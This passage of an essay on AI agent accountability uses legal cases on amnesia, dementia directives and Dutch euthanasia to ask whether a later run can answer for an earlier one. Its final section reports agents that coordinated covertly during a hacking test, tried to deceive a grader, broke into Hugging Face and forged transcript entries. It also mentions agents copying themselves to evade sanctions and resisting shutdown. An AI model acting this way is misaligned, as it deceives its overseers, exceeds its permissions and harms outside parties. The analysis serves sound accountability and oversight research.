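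Dufner's proposal is narrower than Birch's. She would exempt a prisoner who is incapable of remembering his crime from punishment only if doctors can reliably establish the incapacity, he lost the memory involuntarily, and he did not count on losing it to escape punishment. She has late-stage dementia in mind. She argues that a person without the memory can regret that the crime happened, as anyone might, but can't truly regret having committed it.

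This underestimates what people can feel about things they don't remember. A driver who learns that he hit a child during a blackout will surely feel something that a passer-by doesn't, and Craver reports evidence of shame even in people with episodic amnesia. But Dufner also argues that only the offender's memory can show what he intended, so without it there is always a small chance that evidence in his favour will never emerge. Judge Fahy had the same worry about trying Wilson, and it is more serious when the punishment is death.

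### The Tuesday run and *Madison*

Kagan's test is easy to apply to an agent. Suppose the hosting firm's manager gives the Tuesday run Monday's log, tells it that he is withdrawing its access to the server, and asks what the agent did, why that was wrong and why he is withdrawing access. The run can answer clearly and correctly. If Madison had answered as clearly about his own case, a judge would probably have found him competent.

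But the run's answers prove much less. It would answer just as well if the manager showed it the log of a deletion by another company's model and said "you" had done it. Kagan could assume that the state had the right person because a jury had already established that Madison killed Schulte. The manager has no such finding about the Tuesday run, which began after the deletion.

Perhaps the Tuesday run could answer for an act it did not perform. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that a person can be morally responsible for an act without having performed it, even if each agent lasts only a few seconds. A getaway driver, for example, shares the blame for what happens inside the bank. But the driver helped with the robbery, and the Tuesday run, though it has the same weights as the Monday run, did nothing to help on Monday.

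It is also hard to tell whether the run understands its answers. The psychologists who examined Madison could assume that a healthy man who says such things means them, and they were looking for damage. A model has learned from human writing how people explain and apologise, so it would produce a good explanation whether or not it understood anything. Even if the run does understand, its understanding lasts only until the run ends. In that case it is like Kagan's prisoner who can't keep new memories, except that it can follow the explanation perfectly during the run.

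The table shows how the purposes of punishment apply to the run.

| Purpose | What it needs from the offender | If the firm punishes the Tuesday run |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | That he did it and, for Birch, that he remembers it | The Monday run did it, and that run is over |
| Communication | That he understands why | The run can repeat the reasons, but later runs won't know them |
| Deterring the offender | Something to lose, and a lasting lesson | It is unclear what it could lose, and the lesson ends with the run |
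| Deterring others | Nothing | Other runs never hear of it, though developers and firms may |
| Reform | Lasting change | Nothing changes unless somebody edits a file or the weights |
| Incapacitation | That he is still dangerous | Later runs can't delete the archives if they have no access |

Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents do not value either by default, and that giving them such values could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. It is not clear that disapproval would work better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers agents that refuse another agent's requests or record their disapproval of it, and concludes that nobody knows whether this changes the other agent's later conduct.

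Incapacitation works best, but only if the agent can't evade it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company may start another to avoid its debts. This is a small risk for the hosting firm, because it issues the passwords to its own server. The risk would be greater with agents that trade with strangers on the internet.

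### A sanction that changes nothing

Several rows of the table fail because nothing the manager does to the Tuesday run affects the runs after it. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* (2026), call this missing property "consequence reception". A system has it if a sanction durably changes the part of the system that produces its future behaviour. A human housekeeper who loses a week's pay for throwing out a customer's papers would normally meet the four conditions they list.

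1. **Boundary.** There has to be a distinct thing for the sanction to affect. The housekeeper loses the pay, and the cleaner next door does not.
2. **Locus of accumulation.** The effects of sanctions must add up somewhere that lasts. If she loses a second week's pay, she feels it as the second time.
3. **Consolidation.** The experience has to become a lasting change. She is still careful with boxes a year later.
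4. **Substrate response.** The lasting change has to affect what she does. She looks inside a box before she throws it away.

Hu and Rong use "pain" for the signal that causes such a change, and leave open whether the system feels anything. They argue that language-model agents meet none of the four conditions. Attackers can get around a model's safety training, so its character is not a firm boundary. Anyone with access can clear its context window or edit its memory files, and copies of it can run in many places at once. Since the weights do not change while the model is in use, a punishment lasts only as long as the text that describes it to the model.

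The argument about copies is stronger than the one about attackers, because con men can also talk people into acting out of character, and nobody concludes that people have no boundaries. The argument is also weaker for agents with memory files than for memoryless ones, because a note about the Hartley archive may still be there in December. But somebody can easily delete the note, and the run may ignore it or fail to read it.

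Hu and Rong also claim that every theory of punishment presupposes a continuing thing that takes in the consequences and changes its behaviour. This seems right for reform and for deterring the offender, but it can't be right for retribution, because an execution leaves the prisoner with no future behaviour to change. *Madison* requires him to understand his sentence, and whether he would have learned from it is irrelevant. Incapacitation doesn't need the offender to change either, as Hu and Rong partly concede when they say that others can enforce the constraint from outside.

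A system can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A dog that stops stealing food after a few scoldings has durably changed its behaviour, but it couldn't pass the test in *Panetti*. The Tuesday run can explain why the deletion was wrong, but the Wednesday run may still delete another archive. Hu and Rong compare such agents with people who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Some of these patients can describe the rules of the Iowa Gambling Task and predict the losses, yet they keep choosing the bad decks.

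If a sanction can't affect the agent, people will look for someone it can affect, and they may choose badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its emergency braking was switched off for the tests. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal liability. Hu and Rong borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in Vasquez's position, who absorb the blame for a system they can't properly control.

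Hu and Rong propose that, for now, companies should use agents for high-stakes work only under a person who has real control over the agent, is liable in proportion to that control, and can always stop it. The hosting firm's manager could have blocked deletions beforehand, but he couldn't check every command as the agent issued it, and they want control over decisions in real time. Their rule might therefore prohibit much unattended work. That restriction may be reasonable for the care home's medicine reminders, but it would be excessive for clearing old backups.

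### Retraining as a sanction

A developer can make a lasting change to a model by training it further. Suppose the developer of the firm's model obtains Monday's log and writes several thousand similar examples. In each, an agent has to free some space but can't find enough old files, and the right answer is to stop and report the shortfall. Training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. If the developer releases the new version, later runs will probably delete fewer archives, even with no log or memory file in their context windows.

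Hu and Rong accept that such an update meets their fourth condition, because it changes the part of the system that produces its behaviour. They object that somebody can avoid the update by running a copy of the old version, and that later training may overwrite it. A developer can largely address both problems by withdrawing the old version and repeating the deletion test after every later round of training. It can do little if it has published the weights, because others may keep running the copies they have downloaded. So agents can't take in consequences by themselves, but a developer that controls its model can bring about a similar result from outside.

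The bigger difficulty is controlling how far the lesson reaches, because the developer can't give it only to the agent that deleted the archive. In Kagan's example, one child hit a classmate and went home. Retraining is more like changing the temper of every child in the country because of that blow. A clinic that must delete patients' records after a fixed number of years might find that its agent now leaves them in place and asks for permission. Programmers who want to clear temporary files might have to confirm each one. The lesson could also be too narrow, so that the model becomes careful only with folders that look like "hartley-2019".

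Retraining can damage abilities unrelated to the incident. Hu and Rong cite research in which repeated fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, reduced scores on knowledge tests to as low as 26%. They add that safety training is particularly easy to damage this way. Developers can limit such losses by mixing old examples with the new ones and testing the model before release, so they need not avoid retraining altogether. But they should not retrain a model after every complaint, the way a manager might reprimand an employee after every mistake. It would make more sense to collect many incidents, find out which mistakes are common, and check that the correction doesn't cause worse ones.

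Researchers disagree about whether retraining holds an agent to account. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) classes retraining as feedback instead. It argues that a sanction on a person matters because it can change that person's future, whereas engineers who adjust a model after an accident are changing a product. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that updating an AI system can sometimes be part of a sanction. It treats reward and punishment as tools for steering behaviour, with the real aim of protecting users from future harm.

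Each is right about some of the purposes. If Mrs Hartley wants other customers' archives to be safe, successful retraining is better than most punishments, since prison often fails to reform people. But retraining does not condemn anyone, and it makes no difference to the Monday run. It is more like a car maker recalling cars with faulty brakes. The expense may deter the company from skimping on brakes again, but nobody thinks of the recall as punishing the cars.

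Hu and Rong want future agents to be capable of more than this. They cite research that found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence how often it misbehaves. They suggest connecting such representations to outside sanctions and to learning that lasts from one run to the next. The research did not show that the model feels anything, and Hu and Rong acknowledge the concern that such a system might suffer. If it did, it would matter a great deal whether the manager punished the run that deleted the archive or one that had only read about it.

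## Margo and the Dutch euthanasia case: can an earlier self bind a later one?

Alabama tried to punish Vernon Madison for something he had done long before he developed dementia. Families and doctors sometimes have to decide whether to hold a patient with dementia to an earlier wish. For example, a woman may write, while her mind is sound, that doctors should let her die if she ever develops dementia, and then develop it and enjoy her life.

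The best-known example combines a real woman with a hypothetical directive. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now has pneumonia and a week of antibiotics would cure it, should her doctor give them to her?

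According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal answer is to follow a directive if there is one. Otherwise, whoever decides for the patient should try to work out what she would have chosen, and decide by what is good for her only if that is impossible. But the law first developed these rules for patients who had lost consciousness and so, unlike Margo, had no present wishes that could conflict with their old ones.

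### Dworkin and the shape of a whole life

Dworkin had worked out much of his answer in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he asked why we let people make bad decisions about their own lives. He thought we respect people's choices because each of us is responsible for giving our life a character of its own, and he called this the integrity view of autonomy. He rejected the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things they know are bad for them, such as smoking when they would rather stop, or refusing treatment so that somebody else can have it.

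On Dworkin's view, autonomy protects the general ability to see a decision as part of a life with some lasting values, and a person with serious dementia has lost that ability. The ability to make one particular decision, which someone with H.M.'s brief memory might keep, is not enough. Someone who has lost the general ability still has a right to good care, but no right to have others respect a choice that harms him.

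Margo did have that ability when she signed, and Dworkin argued that her right to use it covers decisions about how others treat her later. He called this precedent autonomy, and defended it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while his mind is clear, Dworkin thought doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood has also left him temporarily deranged, and everyone expects him to recover and be horrified that he had a transfusion, Dworkin thought doctors should refuse his demand for one.

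Dworkin argued that the man's earlier decision holds because he can't revoke it while deranged. His future horror can't be the reason, because doctors should treat a clear-headed man even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. Dworkin concluded that a directive stands unless its author changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life.

The example is persuasive partly because the Witness will recover and may have to live for years with a treatment he considers worse than death. Margo will never recover and be horrified that she was given antibiotics. Dworkin could reply that the doctors would wrong her even if she never found out, but the example doesn't show that.

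Dworkin accepted that his view has "austere consequences", since it can mean letting someone die who pleads to live. Doctors might have good reasons to save such a patient, such as ordinary humanity, but he insisted that saving her would violate her autonomy. He also limited the argument to people who had made a decision about the situation they are now in. If a family says that their father loved hiking and would have hated life in a wheelchair, this may help show what is good for him, but it is not a choice he made. Dworkin noted that most people with dementia have left no such decision.

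In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also argued from what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether the things one cares about turn out well. A sailor may have a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat, and Dworkin thought it would make sense to look after the boat for the sailor's sake even after he had died. Margo's enjoyment of painting is an experiential interest. She can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole a good one, but Dworkin held that her earlier judgement still determines her most important interests. He therefore thought her doctor should withhold the antibiotics out of concern for her good as well as respect for her choice.

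Dworkin's argument is strongest for people who fear the loss of their minds more than they fear suffering. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) quotes the Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who wrote that being happy with the Teletubbies, a television programme for toddlers, would be the "culmination" of the horror for him. Telling him that dementia can be pleasant would therefore not address his fear.

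Some critics compare dementia with other disabilities. People who expect life in a wheelchair to be unbearable often change their minds when they find that it isn't. Wijsbek and Nys reply that someone with severe dementia can't change her mind in this way, because she can no longer weigh her old values against her new life. She loses those values without rejecting them. That is a good reply to the claim that Margo has revoked her directive, but she could still have new interests that deserve some weight.

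### Dresser and the woman in front of the doctor

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, argued in 1986 that the person deciding for Margo should look to her present and future, because no decision can affect the past. On this view, it may be a pity that her old wishes will go unmet, but nobody can now remedy that. Dworkin's sailor example is a reply to this argument, because it seems we can still do something for a man who is no longer there to notice. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

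Her argument gains strength from a comparison Jaworska makes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A few years of contented confusion at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas withholding treatment takes away everything the patient has left. Preserving a dead sailor's boat costs his heirs some money, but following the younger Margo's wishes would mean letting the older Margo die.

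Dresser also questioned whether the woman who signed the directive and the woman with dementia are the same person. If identity depends on psychological links like those Parfit described, and dementia destroys nearly all of them, the woman who signed may no longer exist. Dworkin thought identity survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

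Wijsbek and Nys answer that "person" describes a stage in a human being's life. A newborn has not yet reached that stage and someone with advanced dementia may have left it, but the same human being lives through all of it. Friends and nurses who are upset by a patient's decline are upset about what has happened to her. That point is convincing, and it avoids some strange results. If Margo were a new person, her husband would be a widower, and she would have no claim to the savings that now pay for her care.

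Some philosophers take positions in between. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that even if dementia does produce a new individual, the earlier person may keep something like a property right over her successor, much as people have some say over their own corpses. They limit this right to successors who no longer count as persons. The comparison is still odd, because Margo, unlike a corpse, enjoys painting. Jeff McMahan accepts that the individual survives, but argues that the earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the links between them weaken. If he is right, Dresser doesn't need to claim that Margo is somebody else.

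### Jaworska and the capacity to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objects to Dworkin on his own terms. She argues that dementia need not end a patient's ability to form critical interests, and questions whether it ends the capacity for autonomy. She thinks many patients can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Carter explains that someone who values a thing believes she is right to do so, her self-respect depends on it, and it matters to her even if she will not experience the result.

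Suppose a woman who prized her independence above everything wrote that nobody should prolong her life if she got Alzheimer's disease. In the middle stages she no longer cares about independence but cares deeply about her daughter. She may set out to buy her daughter a present and forget on the stairs where she was going. Dworkin thinks she has lost her autonomy because she can't run her life by her own values. Jaworska thinks that having the values is what counts, and that helping her act on them is part of the job of whoever decides for her.

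This is the strongest of the replies to Dworkin for patients in the middle stages, because it sets a patient's present values, rather than her pleasures, against her old values. It is weaker for people who have declined further, and it may not cover Margo. Firlik's description shows that she enjoyed painting. To tell whether she valued it, one would want to know, for example, whether she was ashamed of a bad picture or minded if somebody threw one away.

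Carter suggests Dworkin might have replied that we don't hold people to values they express under a hallucinogenic drug, because those values aren't really theirs, and that dementia alters the mind too. But someone who takes a drug can say which values he stands by once it wears off, whereas Margo's dementia is permanent and her present character is the only one she will have. Carter rejects the reply because she thinks few lives have the unity Dworkin describes, given how often illness and family tragedies change their course. She would go by a patient's current settled preferences and give Margo the antibiotics.

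That seems right when a simple treatment would cure a contented woman. Dworkin has a better case when the patient takes little pleasure in anything and has stopped valuing what she used to value.

### Mrs Cornel's two requests

In 2016 a Dutch doctor had to decide what to do about a real directive. Her patient was a 74-year-old woman to whom Wijsbek and Nys give the pseudonym Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When she was diagnosed with it too, in 2012, she asked in writing for euthanasia at a time when she could no longer live at home with her husband and was "still passably conscious". She added that she definitely did not want to go into an institution.

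In January 2015 she replaced the opening words with a request for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". The change was unfortunate, because an advance directive is meant for a time when its author can no longer judge this. Wijsbek and Nys suggest she probably made it because her specialist had told her that the Dutch medical association, at the time, required patients to confirm the request just before euthanasia. She also told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, adds that in her last year at home she often said she wanted to die, "but not now".

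Mrs Cornel moved into a nursing home in March 2016. A former teacher, she handed out tasks to the other residents and became upset, and sometimes violent, when they ignored her. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But the home's geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked her three times whether she should help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes, and once said it would be going too far. Two independent doctors agreed with Arends that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably, though another doctor, who later testified, had found her cheerful when he saw her.

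In April 2016 Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what it was for. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was giving the injection, and her son-in-law moved her back down. Wijsbek and Nys say he did so gently, and an anaesthetist later agreed with Arends that the movement was a reflex. The committee that reviewed the death thought the movement might have been resistance, and that Arends should have stopped.

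### Five rulings on one death

Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands, with a maximum sentence of twelve years. An act that took effect in 2002 exempts doctors who meet six requirements, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request made while the patient is competent can take the place of a spoken one.

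The review committee thought the two versions of Mrs Cornel's directive contradicted each other and that Arends should therefore have been more cautious. A regional disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors then charged her with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, in the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 Euthanasia Act. A court in The Hague acquitted her in September 2019. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) explain in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that the judges found Mrs Cornel's wish clear when they read the directive together with her conversations with her doctors and family. The judges also found no law that required Arends to seek confirmation from a patient who could not understand the question.

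The procurator general took both cases to the Supreme Court to get the law clarified. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, the profession's leading view was stricter than the act, which had left doctors uncertain. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) ruled on 21 April 2020 that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia on these conditions:

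- The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will.
- The doctor may interpret the request in the light of other evidence of what she intended, as well as its wording.
- The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia alone can cause such suffering, although lawmakers mainly had other illnesses in mind.
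- There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

The court added that a doctor may have reason to sedate a patient beforehand if she might react unpredictably. It upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary appeal board's decision. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that this cancelled Arends's reprimand, but the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains that a ruling in this kind of appeal has no legal consequences for the parties.

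Dutch doctors could not use the ruling to end Margo's life, because she isn't suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst point out that the patient's earlier wishes and her present interests must both favour euthanasia. They would prefer the law to let doctors follow a directive even when the patient seems content, arguing that she considered that possibility when she wrote it. This goes too far, because many people who sign a directive have surely not imagined being happy with dementia.

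In their directives, Margo refused treatment, whereas Mrs Cornel asked a doctor to end her life. Wijsbek and Nys argue that nobody has a right to be killed, so a doctor who declines such a request does not violate the patient's autonomy, but a doctor who treats a patient against her will does. On their view, Margo's directive carries more weight than Mrs Cornel's, although Margo has much more to lose.

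The condition about words and behaviour depends heavily on the doctor. Arends told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said she didn't want euthanasia, because dementia had made such statements meaningless. Wijsbek and Nys agree that Mrs Cornel didn't understand the concept. That is a good reason not to treat her "no" as withdrawing the request, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since a refusal may also show that a patient is frightened or less unhappy than she seems. Buijsen considers both Supreme Court rulings fundamentally flawed.

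### The Netherlands, Belgium and Quebec since 2020

The Dutch review committees changed their guidance in November 2020 to give doctors room to interpret written requests. Euthanasia based on a dementia patient's earlier written request is still rare. Medical Xpress (2020) reports fewer than 20 such cases between 2002 and the 2019 trial. Incomplete figures for 2024 in a document from the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), list 427 notifications of euthanasia for people with dementia, only six of which rested on an earlier written request. Doctors reported 9,958 euthanasia cases in total that year, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026).

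Before the trial, 220 doctors placed a large newspaper advertisement saying that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. Asscher and van de Vathorst also report that the prosecution frightened doctors away from much simpler cases.

In Belgium, an advance request for euthanasia applies only to patients in a coma. De Standaard's *Aantal mensen dat voor euthanasie kiest stijgt nog door vergrijzing* (2026) reports that the government has said it wants to include dementia but shows no sign of starting to do so.

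Since 30 October 2024, people in Quebec with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, such as Alzheimer's disease, have been able to request medical aid in dying in advance. They must make the request while they are still capable and describe the symptoms that should trigger it. Once a patient has lost capacity, doctors or specialised nurses may act on the request only if she repeatedly shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. Canada's federal criminal law did not allow this when the scheme began, so Quebec told its prosecutors not to charge professionals who follow the provincial rules.

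A list of symptoms is better than Mrs Cornel's directive because a nurse can observe whether a woman recognises her children, but not whether she would now "deem the time is right". But symptoms are a poor guide to whether someone's life is worth living, so the patient's suffering still has to be judged separately. Short wording can also fail to achieve what the patient wanted. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes the case of Margaret Bentley, who had written "No nourishment or liquids". A judge took this to refer to tube feeding, so her carers kept feeding her by mouth.

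### Directives for an agent

None of these writers discusses software, so what follows is an inference. Three kinds of text, each with a different author, could serve as a directive for an AI agent.

| Text | Who writes it | Who can change it | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note in a memory file | An earlier run | Later runs, and anyone with access to the file | A diary entry |
| A standing instruction | The manager | The manager, and anyone with access to the file | An employer's rule |
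| A statement of the model's values | The developer | The developer | A school's account of how it wants pupils to turn out |

Suppose the hosting firm has switched to an agent that keeps notes, and the Monday run writes "Don't touch hartley-2019 until she confirms that she has a copy." The note resembles Margo's directive, since one run wrote it to govern another. But Dworkin's reason for obeying Margo's directive doesn't apply, because it depended on her having lost the ability to revise her own decision. The Tuesday run has the same weights as the Monday run and can weigh the same reasons just as well, so it is more like the Witness who changes his mind while thinking clearly.

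The Tuesday run still has good reason to follow the note, because Monday's run probably had information that Tuesday's lacks. Dworkin rejected this explanation for human autonomy, that we should respect a decision because its author was well placed to make it, but it suits notes well. If Mrs Hartley's email confirming the copy has arrived overnight, the note has served its purpose and the Tuesday run can set it aside. Otherwise, the run should leave the archive alone.

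Some runs are diminished. The firm might use a cheaper, weaker model for some runs, or a summary might drop the customer's name halfway through a long one. In those cases, a note from a better-informed run deserves more deference.

Dresser's doubt about authorship clearly applies to the manager's instruction never to delete anything under the customers' folder, since someone other than the run wrote it. But the doubt doesn't weaken the instruction. Margo's directive has authority only if it is her own, while the manager's instruction has authority because the firm runs the server. It binds a run that started on Tuesday in the same way as it binds a new employee. If the run doesn't know whether the instruction covers a duplicate archive, it can also stop and ask the manager what he meant, whereas Mrs Bentley couldn't tell her judge what she had meant.

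In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic encourages Claude to explore what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must be like a human's. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle whether one run should answer for another. Anthropic also advises that when Claude writes memories for itself, it should make them clear and make any approvals they mention easy to verify.

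Anthropic's constitution differs from an advance directive because Anthropic uses it in training, so it helps to form the values of the run that will act on it. Mrs Cornel already had her values when she wrote them down. A run asked whether it agrees with the constitution will probably say yes, partly because it was trained on the text. Anthropic acknowledges this and doesn't treat the model's endorsement as strong evidence that the text is right. Dutch law requires a euthanasia request to be voluntary and well considered, and it is hard to see what would meet that test here. The justification for the constitution has to come from the quality of its reasons and from Anthropic's responsibility for the model.

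A more practical problem is that someone could edit the notes. Mrs Cornel signed both the 2012 and 2015 versions of her directive, so five tribunals could compare them and argue about which words were hers. A memory file usually has no signature. An intruder or a careless colleague could add "Mrs Hartley has confirmed" beneath Monday's note, and the Tuesday run would read it as part of the original. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, said that text in files and tool outputs has no authority by default and that the model should treat it as information, not orders. The same caution makes sense for notes, and the firm can support it by keeping every earlier version of the file with a record of who changed it.

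### A promise made on Monday

Suppose the Monday run had been answering customers' emails and had written to Mrs Hartley, "We will keep your archive until the end of the year," but had saved no note of this. On Tuesday a new run deletes her archive to clear space. Did anybody break a promise?

The Tuesday run didn't knowingly break the promise, since nothing in its context window mentioned it. The Monday run couldn't have kept the promise, because that run ended the same afternoon. But Mrs Hartley relied on the firm, not on either run, as she would have if a receptionist had sent the email and left the job that evening. If the manager lets an agent write to customers in the firm's name, the firm should keep the promises that customers can reasonably take seriously. An offer of free hosting for life might not be one of these.

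A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The case was about a careless statement rather than a broken promise, but the airline's argument would be no better if the chatbot had made a promise. One small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere.

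If the Tuesday run does learn of the promise, it should treat it differently from an ordinary note. Margo could have revoked her directive at any time while she was competent, but only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. So if Monday's note reads "keep this archive, it may be useful", the Tuesday run may decide that it isn't useful and delete it. If the note reads "we told Mrs Hartley we would keep this", the run may not delete the archive just because it would have decided differently, any more than a receptionist on the next shift could.

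Mrs Cornel appointed her husband and daughter to bring her directive to a doctor's attention when she could no longer do so, and without them Arends might never have heard of it. The firm needs someone to do the same for its agents' promises. The manager could require every agent that writes to customers to record its promises in one list, check the list himself, and have the software block any deletion that would break one. The Monday run's promise would then survive the reset, and Mrs Hartley wouldn't have to rely on the next run opening the right file.

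## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

A single run deleted the Hartley archive, so the hosting firm's manager at least knew how many runs he was asking about. In July 2026, about 1,200 runs of OpenAI's models found a way to exchange messages during a test, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone who wants to hold "the agent" accountable for the break-in must first decide what counts as the agent.

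### What happened

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages and the investigators' report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the longer one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

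The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a target program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. Each agent was a single run and was supposed to work alone.

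On the evening of 8 July a run that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a piece of shared internal software, where other runs could see it. Within a few hours more than fifty were using this as a message board. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it didn't exist, and the agents could have passed by simply handing in the flags. (Words like "expected" describe what the agents wrote as they worked. They leave open whether a model expects anything.)

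Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the grader, and on 11 July breaking in became the main activity on the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. Early the next morning, many runs stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What each run kept, and what the board kept

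During a run, an agent had its own working text, which often grew to millions of words or word fragments. It had nothing from earlier runs except what it found on the board. The machines the agents worked on sometimes reset, which returned a run to an earlier state and erased its latest steps from the transcript, the stored record of its reasoning and actions. Its messages on the board survived, and some agents began to save copies of their notes there. H.M. could have kept a diary for the same reason, but everyone else on the board could read these notes and act on them.

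The board also let one run hand its work to another. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent them. In its reasoning, the new agent called the founder its predecessor. It then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. OpenAI's isolated agents had in effect created a shared memory file that nobody at the company had approved.

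On 6 July, after a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the agents' shared software, which erased an earlier message board that agents had been using in late June. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July new agents had set up another board. About five hours later, another agent started the main board without knowing that the other existed. The new agents could not have learned to do this from the lost messages. Most likely, the tendency was in the models' weights, and impossible tasks and shared software triggered it. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had been improvising such boards since at least May.

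### How investigators worked out the motives

The investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

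The agents' reasoning changed the account of why they did it. In July, they seemed to be looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely and warn that the two main motives are hard to tell apart.

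An agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of what it did, and at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained false entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, meant to fool the grader rather than people, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. The comparison with Robert Wilson depended on Monday's log being at least an honest record, and in July some of the accused agents were trying to alter theirs. The hosting firm should therefore keep its logs where its agents cannot reach them.

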